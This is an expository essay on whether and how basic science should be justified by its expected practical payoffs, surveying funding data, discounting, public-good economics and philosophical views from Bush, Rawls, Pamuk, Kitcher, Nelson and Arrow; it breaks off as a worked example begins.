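# Justifying basic science by its expected payoffs

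## What basic science is, and what an expected-value case for it claims

Basic science, or pure research, aims to understand something, with no particular use in view. Examples include cosmology, particle physics, and much of mathematics and biology. Much of its funding is public, and the people who ask for it usually point to practical payoffs, meaning gains in health, income or security that come from using a result, as distinct from the value of knowing it. They argue, as Vannevar Bush did in a famous 1945 report to the American president, that earlier research led to such gains and that today's research probably will too. Since nobody can name the gains in advance, the argument relies on probabilities. The expected value of the research is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, and a government can compare this total with the cost. Philosophers,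 economists and writers on science policy disagree about whether basic science needs such a defence and whether this calculation is a sound way to decide.

### Who pays, and what the current disputes are about

The United States spent $937 billion on research and development in 2023, of which $138 billion, about 15%, went to basic research, according to *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* from NCSES, the federal statistics office for science. In 2024, the federal government funded 40% of basic research and business funded 34%, while universities carried out 48% of it, according to the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026). Charities matter mainly in universities and nonprofit institutes. The Science Philanthropy Alliance's *Science Philanthropy Indicators Report 2026* (2026) estimates that they funded about 21% of basic and applied research there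 in 2024, while the federal government funded half.

The White House asked Congress to cut federal funding of basic research by a third for 2026, from $44.7 billion to $29.5 billion (NCSES, *Federal budget authority for basic research, by budget function*). Congress refused, and Zhang (2026), in *Congress Set to Finalize Science Budgets Rejecting Trump Cuts*, described a bipartisan deal that raised or lowered agencies' budgets by single-digit percentages. For 2027, the White House requested $4 billion for the National Science Foundation (NSF), which had $8.75 billion in 2026, and a House subcommittee offered $7 billion (FABBS, *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF*, 2026). In November, McKenzie (2026) reported in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* that the Senate's draft would give NSF a modest increase instead, with a funding deadline of 11 December. The purpose of the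 funding is also at issue. Widder (2026) calculates in *IMHO* that NSF's research account was as large in 2026 as in 2024, but that its technology directorate grew by 46% while the six older research directorates lost 16%.

Public research funding in Britain is rising, and the dispute is over how to divide it. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder, has £38.6 billion for four years, and its *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* divides its work into curiosity-driven research, government priorities and support for innovative companies. The new money goes mainly to fields such as artificial intelligence and quantum technology, while STFC, the council for particle physics and astronomy, has a flat budget, according to 文 (2026) in *英国物理学家和天文学家对经费削减感到愤怒*, a Chinese summary of *Nature*'s reporting. Britain has withdrawn about £49 million from an upgrade at the CERN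 laboratory and will stop paying £2.8 million a year for the radio telescopes that include the Lovell dish at Jodrell Bank. STFC blamed rising costs and said it would invest where the "long-term impact" was greatest. Its critics often appeal to impact too. The Liverpool physicist Tara Shears warned that the cuts would deprive industry of skilled people and new technology, and eventually reduce growth. The October Budget cut departments' capital budgets, which include research spending, by a further 1%, as Coe (2026) explained in *The Budget*. In mid-November, physicists and astronomers warned of a "spiral of decline" in Times Higher Education's *UKRI's 'move fast and break things' attitude 'damaging system'* (2026).

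### Basic, applied and use-inspired research

The discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle physicists sought in order to explain the origin of mass, is a clear case of basic science. It taught them a great deal but has little practical use. Applied research aims at a particular practical result. For example, the people who found a way to ship a COVID-19 vaccine at only moderately cold temperatures solved a pressing problem but learned nothing fundamental about viruses. Both examples come from Shaw (2022), who calls such clear cases outliers in *Revisiting the Basic/Applied Science Distinction*. Use-inspired research seeks the understanding needed to solve a practical problem. Donald Stokes, a political scientist, took Louis Pasteur as the model. Pasteur wanted to improve the making of alcohol from beet juice, and problems like this led him deeper into microbiology.

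Shaw argues that the labels are still meaningful even if most projects mix understanding with use, as surveys of researchers suggest, because a funder can ask which part of the mixture justifies the funding. For example, the isolation of the poliovirus in 1908 filled a gap in what biologists knew about the evolution of viruses and opened the way to Jonas Salk's vaccine in the 1950s. A funder who cares only about understanding pays for the evolutionary knowledge and treats the vaccine as a happy accident, while one who cares only about use pays for the prospect of a vaccine.

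Basic and applied science are also harder to tell apart over long periods. Max Planck's work on the radiation of hot bodies, around 1900, helped to found quantum physics, and by the end of the century climate modellers depended on it. Practical work can turn into basic science too. Technicians in the Second World War struggled to read noisy radar signals, and some 20 years later reflection on their problem led to detection theory, which psychologists took up. Shaw concludes that over long periods a funder cannot tell which proposals are basic and which applied, and keeps the distinction only for "urgent science". Research is urgent if the people and equipment are available, if it can predictably deliver the knowledge by the time it is needed, and if there is a moral reason for the hurry. Shaw thinks a five-year forecast about aircraft batteries can be reasonable, but finds, in a rough survey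 of the evidence, that scientists' forecasts of research get much worse beyond about five years.

The examples do not support so strong a conclusion. Planck was not trying to model the climate, and later uses of his work do not change his aim, so basic science can still be defined by its aim. The examples are better evidence that it is hard to predict from a project's aim whether and when it will have a practical payoff. An expected-value case therefore needs some other basis for its probabilities.

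The philosopher of science Heather Douglas would drop the pair of terms altogether. Her essay of spring 2026, Issues in Science and Technology's *A Science Funding System Beyond the Linear Model*, sorts research into six kinds:

- mission-directed research, which aims to solve a practical problem
- engaged public research, which scientists plan together with patients or a local community
- private-interest research, which companies mostly pay for
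- regulatory research, which tests whether a drug or pesticide should go on sale
- Big Science infrastructure, such as colliders, telescopes and large databases
- curiosity-based research, which is the nearest to basic science

Each would have its own funding and its own test of success. The US Defense Department once stopped funding a line of ecological research on its bases because the results no longer helped it manage the land, although the science was still interesting. Douglas regards that as proper for a mission. A reply in Issues in Science and Technology's *What Kind of Research Do You Do?* (2026) welcomed the scheme but warned that it would do little for researchers' careers as long as universities keep promoting people for articles and grants. The categories are also awkward in places, since a collider counts as infrastructure and a small grant in theoretical physics as curiosity,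 even when the physicists in both cases want to know the same thing.

### Expected value and the terms that go with it

Take a project that costs $5 million. It has a 2% chance of leading to a benefit worth $1,000 million, and otherwise it leads to nothing of use. Its expected value, in millions of dollars, is

0.02 × 1,000 + 0.98 × 0 = 20,

or four times the cost. The project will never return $20 million, of course. It will return $1,000 million or nothing, and nothing is far likelier. Twenty million is what such projects would return on average if a funder backed a great many of them and their fortunes were independent. Even a funder with 50 of them runs a 36% risk that every one fails.

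This sum ignores time. Economists mark down later benefits by a discount rate, a yearly percentage, partly because money not spent today could earn a return elsewhere and partly because people in the future will probably be richer, so that a given sum will matter less to them. (Many philosophers accept those reasons but refuse to count people's welfare for less merely because they live later.) At a rate *r*, a benefit *B* that arrives in *t* years is worth *B* / (1 + *r*)^*t* today:

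| A benefit of 1,000 that arrives in | Worth today at 3% | Worth today at 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 915 | 816 |
| 30 years | 412 | 131 |

Suppose the payoff in the example is 30 years away. At a discount rate of 3%, the expected value falls from $20 million to about $8.2 million, which still covers the $5 million cost. At 7% it falls to about $2.6 million, which does not cover the cost, even though the science and the odds are the same. Basic research tends to pay off late, so a case for it depends far more on the discount rate than a case for improving next year's product does.

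Budget disputes are usually about whether to spend more or less on research. The answer depends on the marginal return, which is the benefit from the next or last dollar spent, and this may differ from the average return. Suppose 100 grants of $1 million each produced $500 million in benefits, an average of $5 per dollar spent. If a few projects produced nearly all of that, and any sensible funder would have backed them first, the 101st grant may produce very little. But if reviewers cannot tell in advance which projects will succeed, as Douglas maintains about curiosity-based research, the 101st grant should do about as well as the others, at least until capable applicants run out. So a high average return does not by itself show how much benefit a 20% cut would eliminate.

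What would have happened without the spending matters just as much. If another laboratory would have made the same discovery five years later, the money bought five years of earlier use. For a discovery worth $100 million a year, that comes to $500 million before discounting, much less than the value of everything that ever follows from the discovery. Businesses pay for about a third of American basic research, so a government has to ask how much of the work would go on without its help.

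The usual argument for government funding of basic science is that a published finding is close to a public good, meaning that many people can use it at once and it is hard to exclude those who do not pay. When a company funds basic research, part of the benefit goes to rivals and strangers. Economists call such benefits spillovers, and they call the gain to everyone, including people who did not pay, the social return. A company that considers only its own return will therefore spend too little. The AAU, an association of research universities, observes that private money goes mostly to applied research and development, where the path to a profit is clearer. National Science Board figures support this, with basic research making up 6% of American business spending on research and development in 2023 and 24% of federal R&D commitments in 2024.

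The public-good argument also applies between countries, though its defenders mention this less often. Researchers in Seoul can read a paper from Manchester for free, so a British minister who counts only British gains will undercount the social return. The argument explains why companies would leave a worthwhile project unfunded, but it doesn't show that any given project is worth its cost.

### Three questions that people run together

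People who argue about the payoffs of basic science may be arguing about any of these:

1. Is a practical payoff necessary to justify the funding?
2. Is a large enough expected payoff sufficient to justify it?
3. Is expected value the right way to count?

Douglas doesn't think practical payoffs are necessary to justify curiosity-based research. She argues that it deserves money because people care about knowledge, even if the uses are distant or never come. A common opposing argument, which Shaw traces to the philosopher Philip Kitcher among others, is that in a democracy the public's needs should guide research because the public pays for it. That argument still allows for funding research into where mass comes from if the public wants to know and is willing to pay. Shaw doubts that funders could count on that interest and support.

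Someone who thinks only practical benefits count can still deny that a large expected payoff is enough to justify funding research. Julian Reiss and Kitcher have proposed a "fair share" principle for medical research, under which each disease should receive resources in proportion to the suffering it causes. Suppose a disease causes 1% of the world's suffering but offers the cheapest advances. An expected-value calculation would favour spending heavily on it, while the fair-share principle would give it only 1% of the budget. Also, a project may be worth four times its cost and still be a poor choice if the same money would do more good elsewhere.

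Other critics doubt the method itself, and they may include people who care only about practical results. In 1940 the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi pointed to the discharge lamps then starting to light the roads. The lamps depended on atomic theory that Planck, Einstein, Rutherford and Bohr had developed between 1900 and 1912. A planner in 1900 would have had to foresee mass motoring, the need for better street lighting, and a lamp based on discoveries that nobody had yet made. It is hard to say what probability that planner should have assigned. A critic may also accept the probabilities but object to the gamble, arguing that a government should not spend taxes on a 2% chance when a safer use of the money is available.

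Expected value is a rule for weighting values by their probabilities. It doesn't settle what has value, and people most often confuse the two questions when they discuss the worth of knowledge itself. A telescope with no practical payoff might cost $5 million and have a 60% chance of settling a question about the early universe. If citizens would together pay $12 million for the answer, the telescope's expected value is 0.6 × $12 million = $7.2 million, which is more than it costs, even though none of that value is practical. An astronomer who says that telescopes need no practical justification is therefore rejecting only the view that benefits must be practical, and can still use expected value to choose between two telescopes. To reject the method, the astronomer would also have to claim that the worth of knowledge can't be measured on the same scale as health and money, that nobody can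 estimate the probabilities, or that multiplying value by probability is the wrong way to treat risk.

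## Deciding which benefits may count

Anyone adding up the benefits of research must first decide which ones to count. Cures and new industries plainly count. It is less clear whether a government may count the satisfaction of knowing how galaxies form, since many of the people who pay for the telescope do not care. Writers on the subject disagree about what is valuable, and nearly as much about who should decide.

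### Jobs, health and defence

Vannevar Bush ran American military research in the Second World War, and in November 1944 President Roosevelt asked him what the government could do for science in peacetime. Bush (1945), in *Science—the Endless Frontier*, promised more jobs, higher wages, shorter hours, better crops, cures for diseases and a stronger defence. He wanted the government to pay for basic research in universities and to let scientists choose what to study. His reasoning comes down to four premises:

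1. A government should promote employment, health and national security.
2. Progress in all of these depends on a steady flow of new basic knowledge.
3. The knowledge comes fastest when scientists follow their own curiosity.
4. Companies and private donors will not pay for enough of it.

Few people dispute that governments should promote jobs, health and security. Bush also had figures to support his claim about private money. Between 1930 and 1940, annual research spending by industry and government, nearly all of it applied, rose from $140 million to $309 million, while spending by colleges and universities rose only from $20 million to $31 million. The universities were falling behind, but that doesn't show how much basic research was needed.

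Bush gave examples to support his claim that progress depends on new basic knowledge. He wrote that penicillin had saved countless soldiers and radar had helped win the war. The American army's death rate from disease had fallen from 14.1 per thousand in the First World War to 0.6 in the Second. By 1939 millions of people worked in industries that had not existed in 1918, such as radio, air conditioning and plastics. But a list of successes leaves out the research that led nowhere, and it can't show what would have happened without the research. Some of the examples also point to other causes. Bush wrote that most war research applied existing knowledge, and that penicillin reached the troops in time because the government coordinated its development. He added that wartime medicine had drawn on a backlog of earlier basic research. That is plausible, but then basic and directed research share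 the credit, and the examples don't show which of them should get additional funding.

Another awkward case in Bush's history is nineteenth-century America, where, he wrote, mechanics made great technical advances by building largely on the discoveries of European scientists. So a country could once prosper on basic science that others had paid for. Bush thought this was no longer possible, partly because the war had ravaged Europe, but Europe has long since recovered.

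Bush made the case most strongly when he called it statistically certain that some fraction of basic research would lead to "important and highly useful discoveries". He was probably right, but a programme can be almost certain to produce some successes and still cost more than they are worth. A thousand independent projects, each with a 1% chance of success, have a 99.996% chance of producing at least one success. If each costs $1 million, the programme costs $1 billion and should produce about ten successes, so it pays for itself only if a success is worth more than $100 million on average. Bush estimated that his programme, which included some applied research, would cost $10 million a year at first, rising to about $50 million. He did not estimate what fraction of the projects would succeed or what a success would be worth.

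The premise about curiosity had the least support. The political theorist Pamuk (2018), in *Justifying Public Funding for Science*, points out that no country had yet funded basic research publicly on such a scale, so Bush could not have had direct evidence that free scientists would produce the benefits he described. Nor did he explain how their choices would lead to those particular benefits. Pamuk compares Bush's reasoning to the classical economists' case for free markets, in which everyone pursues a private profit and society gains. Polanyi later used the same comparison to defend scientific freedom. In *Science's Social Responsibility* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2002), the philosopher Dale Jamieson notes that defence lawyers and business executives also say the public will gain most if it leaves them alone, and that most of us no longer believe this of professions other than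 our own.

Bush's claim may still be true, and historians and economists can test it against the record of inventions and of returns on research. But he took a risk by relying on it so heavily. Apart from a mention of "our cultural progress" in his covering letter, he defended basic science almost entirely by its material results, and anyone who adopts his argument has little to say in defense of a field that produces none.

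### Knowledge for its own sake

Scholars were uneasy about defending science by its uses long before Bush. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon recommends astronomy because soldiers, farmers and sailors need to know the seasons, and Socrates teases him for fearing that people will think he is recommending useless studies. Malescio quotes the exchange in *Justifying the funding of basic science* (2007) and thinks nothing has changed since.

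The physicist Robert Wilson gave the best-known modern refusal to argue like Glaucon in April 1969, when he testified to a congressional committee about the accelerator he was to build at Fermilab, in Illinois. Scientific American's *Protons and Pistols* reports that physics had enjoyed two decades of generous support after the atomic bomb, but many in Congress could not see what such an expensive machine would do for the country. Perricone reprints the exchange in *Some Words of Wilson*. Senator John Pastore asked whether the accelerator had any bearing on national security, and Wilson, who had worked on the bomb himself, said it had none. Pastore then asked whether it would help the United States compete with the Russians. Wilson replied that it would do so only in the long run, through the technology that might develop. Otherwise it belonged with painting, sculpture and poetry, among the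 things that Americans honour in their country. He said it had nothing to do directly with defending the country "except to make it worth defending". APS's *This Month in Physics History* (2018) credits him and a handful of other physicists with convincing Congress, and suggests that the laboratory might not exist without them.

Wilson's answer is incomplete as an argument for funding. The argument needs to establish that some knowledge is valuable apart from its use and that a government may spend taxes on such things, and to give some reason to think this machine was worth its price. Wilson mainly addressed the first point. But much of what he described was pride and mutual respect, which are benefits to people, so an economist could in principle ask citizens what they would pay for them. The stronger view is that knowledge would be worth having even without these benefits.

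That view goes back at least to Aristotle, who ranked goods pursued for their own sake above goods pursued for the sake of something else. J. Britt Holbrook traces its influence in *What Is Science in the National Interest?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2018). Aristotle put the life of contemplation at the top and wanted laws to secure it, so on his view society should serve science. Holbrook finds the same attitude in a 2016 *New York Times* editorial about LIGO, the observatory that first detected gravitational waves. The NSF had spent $1.1 billion on it over 40 years, and the editorial treated the discovery being "simply cool" as justification enough.

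Philosophers have better arguments for valuing knowledge for its own sake than that it is cool. Jones (1997) argues in *Why Do We Value Knowledge?* that usefulness alone cannot explain why people value knowledge. A dying astronomer, for instance, may badly want to hear whether a telescope has found what she predicted, though she will never use the answer. The example shows that people value some knowledge apart from its use, but not that they are right to, or that such knowledge deserves a subsidy.

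Most truths also seem hardly worth knowing. Grimm (2008) imagines being invited to spend an evening memorising the phone book of Topeka, Kansas. If truth is always worth pursuing, anyone who declines has missed a chance to enrich their mind, a conclusion Grimm finds ridiculous. Nick Treanor, in *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*, discusses a related argument. It holds that knowing deep truths of physics is better than knowing the number of grains of sand on the nearest beach, so the aim of inquiry can't simply be to know as much as possible. He suspects that the argument assumes a particular way of measuring how much a person knows, without defending it. On another measure, someone who understands gravity may know more than someone who has counted the sand.

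Funders have to rank knowledge by its value, even if every truth is worth a little, though usually less than the trouble of learning it. If all truths were worth the same, the best investment would be counting sand, because sand is cheap to count. One proposal is to rank knowledge by how much it helps people to understand. Greco (2021), in *The value of knowledge*, reports Duncan Pritchard's view that understanding is especially valuable, and knowledge as such is not, because only understanding is a genuine intellectual achievement. By that standard, a theory of how galaxies form is worth much more than a phone book.

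*Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science* (Keren, 2013) explains that Philip Kitcher accepts that science should seek only significant truths, but denies that a truth can be significant apart from people's interests and circumstances. If he is right, a physicist can't give a senator an objective measure of what knowledge is worth, and must instead persuade the senator's constituents to share an interest in it. This is hard, according to Scientific American's *Science, priorities, and the challenges of sharing a world*, because scientists value something that the public seems not to value. Citing the past payoffs of basic research doesn't help, because it only gives people a reason to value research as a "mystery box" that will contain something useful.

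### Taxing people who do not share the ideal

Even if knowledge of the early universe is valuable in itself, a taxpayer who has no interest in it can ask why she should pay for it. Many liberal philosophers hold that a state should not take sides between reasonable views about what makes a life good, and spending her taxes on cosmology because contemplation is noble seems to do that.

John Rawls, the most influential of these philosophers, addressed the problem in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and Pamuk reconstructs his view of science. Rawls separated spending that justice requires, such as on courts and a fair tax system, from spending that citizens happen to want, such as on the arts and sciences. Everyone must contribute to the first kind, but each person should pay for the second only in proportion to the benefit they receive. A separate part of government, the exchange branch, would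 approve spending of the second kind only if everyone consented to both the proposal and a plan for sharing its cost. Rawls took this unanimity rule from the economist Knut Wicksell.

Suppose a telescope costs $90 and a country has three taxpayers. The telescope is worth $60 to Ann, $40 to Ben and nothing to Carl. Its total worth of $100 exceeds its cost, so it would pass a test of total benefit no matter who paid. But if each of them pays $30, Carl loses $30, and under the unanimity rule he can veto the plan. The exchange branch would look for a different division. If Ann pays $54, Ben $36 and Carl nothing, Ann and Ben both gain, Carl loses nothing, and all three can agree.

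The rule works only if people are honest about what they want. Ben can claim that the telescope is worth only $30 to him so that he pays no more than that. If Ann also understates its value and says $50, their reported total is $80 and the telescope isn't built, although it was worth $100 to them. This is the free-rider problem. Everyone has the same reason to understate, so a country that followed the rule would provide too few public goods. Pamuk adds that even among honest people the rule would permit very little, since one person who is bound to lose from a project can block it. For basic science, the exchange branch would also have to guess at tax shares, because nobody knows in advance who will gain from the practical payoffs.

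Brian Barry, another political philosopher, thought that Rawls had asked for too much. In *Justice as Impartiality* (1995), he argued that people can settle disagreements about public goods in the same way as other political disagreements, by a fair procedure such as majority rule. An opera lover may appeal to the excellence of opera if this view gets no special advantage in the vote. The losers pay, but they gain from the system as a whole, because opera lovers and football fans subsidise each other. The bargain is worse for people who nearly always lose. Barry had suggested in earlier work that people would choose majority rule only if they could expect to be in the majority at least half the time.

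Rawls came to a similar view in his later books. He let voters decide on public goods that justice does not require, and accepted that a just society may spend heavily on "grand projects in art and science". He did not restrict the reasons voters might give, so Bush's promise of jobs and Wilson's comparison with poetry would both be acceptable.

Of the two rules, Barry's is the better guide to science funding, mainly because nobody could run the exchange branch. But it protects basic science only while a majority wants that science. Pamuk discusses two studies that American conservatives mocked as a waste of taxes, one of duck genitalia and one that put shrimps on a treadmill. The duck researcher defended basic research in general, which makes sense if nobody can tell in advance which odd project will matter. The shrimp researcher pointed out that the health of sea creatures affects the safety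 of seafood. Voters may reject both answers, and they have good reason to ask for more justification when a project is very expensive and remote from anything they want. In the 1990s the American government abandoned the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator that was already under construction.

Legislators can also vote on which benefits count. Issues in Science and Technology recounts how Representative Lamar Smith proposed requiring every NSF grant to serve the national interest, and listed the goals that would qualify. When critics said that his bill would have killed LIGO, he answered that LIGO would qualify because it promoted the progress of science. Congress then passed a modified version that dropped that goal and kept seven others, including economic competitiveness, health, defence, public understanding of science and wider participation in science by women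 and under-represented groups. The list does not rank these goals, and Holbrook asks how the NSF should choose between a proposal that helps the economy and one that helps schools. On Barry's view, a perfectly fair vote can still produce a muddled policy.

Philosophers have argued for longer about arts funding, where the same objection arises. Ronald Dworkin wrote that no government should justify its spending by assuming that it is more worthwhile to look at a Titian than to watch football. Hume (2024), in *Neutrality, Cultural Literacy, and Arts Funding*, notes that liberals disagree about how far this neutrality extends. Rawls applied it to constitutional questions and basic justice, while Jonathan Quong applies it to everyday decisions too. For Quong, a majority that votes to fund opera because opera is noble still acts wrongly. Hume looks for a benefit that people share as citizens,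 whatever they think of art. He argues that arts funding makes a society more culturally literate, so that its members, including those who never visit a gallery, understand one another better. He does not accept every public good as a justification. A theocracy could broadcast religious services to everybody, but it could not defend them to citizens of other faiths. He also requires a policy to be an effective way of providing the shared benefit compared with the alternatives.

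Science meets part of this test more easily than opera does, because anyone can use a published result, while a theatre has limited seats. The harder part is finding a benefit of science that people have reason to want simply as citizens.

### What a democracy needs to know

Pamuk proposes such a benefit. She accepts that the state should not impose one group's ideal on another, but thinks Rawls was wrong to class science with opera and lacrosse fields. Modern states treat science as their authority on matters of fact, and she argues that this gives all citizens an interest in it, for three reasons.

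The simplest reason is that governments need facts to make effective policy. Officials can't establish on their own whether smoking causes cancer or whether vaccines cause autism. A dictatorship would have the same reason to pay for research, as Pamuk acknowledges. But citizens of a democracy also need knowledge that does not come from the state. Officials often defend their decisions by citing experts, and voters without access to independent experts cannot challenge those decisions. Finally, research affects which problems reach the political agenda and which solutions seem possible. Climate scientists concentrated early on the physical causes of warming, and for many years research on adaptation and new technology received less money, which left governments with fewer options.

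Pamuk thinks funding research is sometimes a matter of justice. If a state owes help to disaster victims, and certain research is necessary to help them, it owes them that research too. She admits that it will often be very unclear whether a given project would produce the right knowledge in time.

Pamuk's argument also restricts how the state may spend the money. Bush wanted scientists to control it. Pamuk replies that if funding decisions affect what a democracy can later decide, citizens should help set priorities, both between fields and in the range of approaches a field pursues. She would still let scientists judge the quality of proposals, partly because a government might cut off research to suppress inconvenient findings.

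This is a good argument for funding toxicology, epidemiology and climate science, even if they never raised anyone's income. It is much weaker for cosmology, because no tax or safety rule depends on what happened in the first second of the universe, and no voter needs to know it to hold a minister to account. Pamuk mentions space exploration, but as one of the fields whose share of the budget citizens should decide by their own values, so cosmology's funding would again depend on Barry's vote.

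A defender of cosmology could try to extend the argument by saying that a country that trains people in difficult physics has experts to call on in an emergency. Bush observed that many of the leaders in developing radar had been studying the atomic nucleus before the war. But this is a claim about practical payoffs, and it needs the same evidence as Bush's other claims. The defender would also have to show that cosmology trains such people better, or more cheaply, than more useful fields do. The defender could instead argue that nobody knows which field the next political problem will involve. That supports keeping some capacity in many fields, but it doesn't justify any particular billion-dollar telescope.

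### Well-ordered science

Actual voters may know little about science and ignore the needs of others, while scientists have careers to protect. Kitcher's proposal is meant to avoid both problems. He calls science well-ordered when its research agenda matches the one ideal deliberators would choose. As Issues in Science and Technology summarises the procedure, people who represent different outlooks begin with their own preferences, then learn from scientists what each line of research might achieve, listen to one another and revise what they want. They agree on which questions matter and how much. Impartial experts then estimate the chances of answering those questions, a disinterested arbitrator draws up possible agendas, and the deliberators vote.

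This discussion does not have to take place. Kitcher thought that staging it with real people would probably be an extraordinarily bad idea, because they are less well informed and less considerate than the ideal deliberators. Its imagined result is a standard for judging institutions. He used it to criticise medical research for the "10/90 gap", the estimate that only 10% of health research money goes to the diseases that cause 90% of the world's burden of disease. Leaving aside differences in how easy it is to make progress on each disease, he believed that ideal deliberators would adopt his fair-share principle instead.

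Larroulet Philippi (2019), in *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem*, objects that nobody can know what Kitcher's deliberators would decide. Rawls also imagined a hypothetical choice, but a simpler one, in which the deliberators know nothing about their own circumstances, want the same basic goods and choose from a short list of principles. Kitcher's deliberators represent every outlook in the world, including those of people not yet born, and have to produce a whole research programme. Even the fair-share principle does not follow, because they might instead give priority to diseases of the worst-off, put equal effort into every disease, or aim for equal results and so spend most on the diseases that are hardest to treat. They could at least measure suffering in medicine, but to compare health with education or cosmology they would need a common measure, which Kitcher does not supply.

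He replied to earlier critics that without an ideal, attempts at improvement are guesswork. Larroulet Philippi answers with Amartya Sen's argument that people can recognise a reduction in discrimination as progress without a picture of perfect justice. Similarly, it seems that people can see that a neglected tropical disease deserves more research money than it gets without knowing the ideal medical budget.

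Keren asks why an imaginary vote should have any authority, even if we knew its result. Some reasons for democracy apply only to real votes, such as the idea that taking part in politics may improve people's characters. Keren argues that equality does not support the proposal either. People have a right to spend their own money on whatever research they like. And when the only value of a truth lies in knowing it, the scientists who devoted their lives to finding it have more at stake than other people, so a principle that weighs everyone's welfare might give them a larger say.

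That last point is less convincing when the money is public. The scientists may have the most to gain, but taxpayers bear the cost, and Ann's enthusiasm for the telescope did not justify making Carl pay for it. Keren's own suggestion is more useful. If a funder has reason to think that fair and well-informed people would reject its agenda, it should take that as a warning and look for interests it has ignored.

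Jamieson's objection matters most for basic science. Kitcher wanted to preserve research into the ultimate nature of things, but his procedure doesn't guarantee it. The deliberators might drop particle physics and spend the money on fighting old age. If Kitcher accepts that result, well-ordered science offers basic science no special protection, but if he rules it out in advance, the deliberation no longer decides what is worth knowing. Fernández Pinto (2015), in *Commercialization and the Limits of Well-Ordered Science*, adds that the ideal is a poor guide to current science because Kitcher underestimated how commercial research has become.

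### What each position implies for the calculation

The positions give different answers to the three questions of the opening section:

| Position | Is a practical payoff necessary? | Is a large expected payoff sufficient? | Is expected value the right way to count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material benefit | Yes | Yes, if no other use of the money would do more | Yes, for a whole programme of research |
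| Knowledge for its own sake | No | It may be, but it is not the main point | Only if knowledge and money share a scale |
| Consent of every taxpayer | No, if people want the knowledge | No, because some may pay more than they gain | Only for each person's own gains and costs |
| A fair vote | No | No, because voters may refuse | Voters may use it or ignore it |
| Public need | No, since accountability counts too | No, because citizens should help set priorities | In part, though it does not settle what justice requires |
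| Ideal deliberation | No, if the deliberators value the knowledge | No | As advice about the odds |

Only the material case requires a practical payoff, and even Bush did not require one from each project. The other positions allow funding for cosmology if somebody's interest in it counts, but they differ over whose interest does. On nearly all the positions, a large expected payoff is a strong reason for funding, but for Rawls, Barry and Pamuk it is not sufficient, because they also care about who pays and who decides.

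A calculation should list practical payoffs, the value of the knowledge and any benefit to public decisions on separate lines. Suppose a telescope costs $5 million, has expected practical payoffs of $2 million, and offers knowledge that citizens value at $7 million. Its benefits exceed its cost only if the knowledge counts, which a single total of $9 million would hide.

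## Writing down the expected value of a research project

A company and a government can agree on a project's odds and cost and still have good reason to make opposite decisions about funding it. Suppose a project costs $10 million and has a 5% chance of producing benefits worth $400 million. Its expected benefit is $20 million, so society gains by funding it. But a company that could collect only a quarter of the benefits would expect a return of $5 million and turn the project down. Around 1960, two economists with ties to the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, explained why basic research is especially prone to this problem.

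### Why companies spend too little on basic research

One of them, Richard Nelson, concentrated on spillovers in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959). The results of basic research are often most valuable to other researchers, and the payoff may take longer than a company can wait. Nelson thought that companies with many different products were the most likely to pay for such work, because they had more ways to use an unexpected result. *The Economics of Invention* (Nelson, 1959) gives the example of Du Pont, where the chemist Wallace Carothers began studying long-chain molecules with no practical objective. The company expected to be able to use almost any breakthrough in a new field of chemistry. Carothers's team found that a rod dipped into one of the molten materials drew out filaments, and the project turned to fibres and produced nylon.

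Kenneth Arrow added two problems in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the first of which is risk. Arrow held that a risky project is worth doing if its expected return exceeds the market rate, however widely the results vary, but a company that cannot spread its losses will avoid it. Insurance doesn't solve this, because a laboratory insured against failure has less reason to succeed. A large corporation with many small projects can act as its own insurer, though Arrow considered that an imperfect solution.

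The other problem is that knowledge is hard to sell. A buyer can't tell what a piece of information is worth until she has seen it, and by then she has it for nothing. The first customer can also pass it on. Patents only partly help. If tests show that a metal resists heat, then in principle everyone who uses the metal for that reason should pay the discoverer, and so should a chemist who is inspired to test related metals, and so should anyone who gains from what the chemist finds. No patent office could keep track of all this. Even a perfect patent would do some harm, because letting one more person use a finding costs society nothing, and any price above zero keeps some people from using it.

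Arrow concluded that private companies will invest too little in research, and that the shortfall will be greatest in basic research, whose results are used only in other research. A company can usually profit from such results only by keeping them from others, which slows everybody else down. In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”* (2006), Nelson admits that he was wrong to think the law ruled out patents on scientific findings. He still thinks such patents are a mistake, because progress depends on many people trying competing ideas and a patent holder can stop them from doing so.

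None of this shows that a government will do better. A reviewer of *Science Bought and Sold*, an essay collection that reprints both papers, complained in 2004 that Nelson and Arrow had compared real markets with an ideal and never asked whether officials have better incentives than managers. The reviewer also cited the biochemist Terence Kealey, who argues that companies need their own scientists to use other people's discoveries, and may have to let those scientists do open research to attract them. Kealey adds that the rich countries grew rich before their governments paid for much science. The need to attract scientists helps explain why companies fund any basic research, but not why they would fund enough. The history shows that a country can grow without much public science, but it doesn't show how much more the country would have grown with it.

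Nelson did argue for spending more. Companies that do basic research presumably stop when the last dollar returns only a dollar to them. Other people gain from that dollar too, so it is worth more than a dollar to society, and if public laboratories can do the same work as cheaply, the government should pay for more of it. Nelson conceded that the argument was not conclusive, because public and private laboratories don't do the same kind of research. Even if it is right, it doesn't establish how much more to spend, or on what. Arrow's formal answer was to keep spending until the last dollar of research does as much expected good as it would do elsewhere. To apply that rule, a funder needs a way to value a project.

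### The formula for a single project

The opening section's examples dealt with odds, delay and rival discoverers one at a time. Together they give

net expected value = Σ *p*ᵢ × (1 − *a*ᵢ) × *B*ᵢ / (1 + *r*)^*t*ᵢ − *C*

where Σ means "add up over all the possible outcomes" and, for each outcome *i*:

- *p*ᵢ is its probability. The outcomes must not overlap, and they must cover everything that could happen, including nothing useful, so the probabilities add up to 1.
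- *B*ᵢ is the benefit to everyone, valued at the time it arrives, minus whatever it costs to turn the result into something people can use.
- *a*ᵢ is the share of that benefit that would have come anyway.
- *t*ᵢ is the delay in years.

Here *r* is the discount rate, and *C* is the present cost of the research, including the value of what the researchers would otherwise have done. *B*ᵢ is negative if outcome *i* is harmful. A company would use the same formula but count only the part of each *B*ᵢ that it could collect.

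Here is an invented project that costs $5 million, with a discount rate of 3%:

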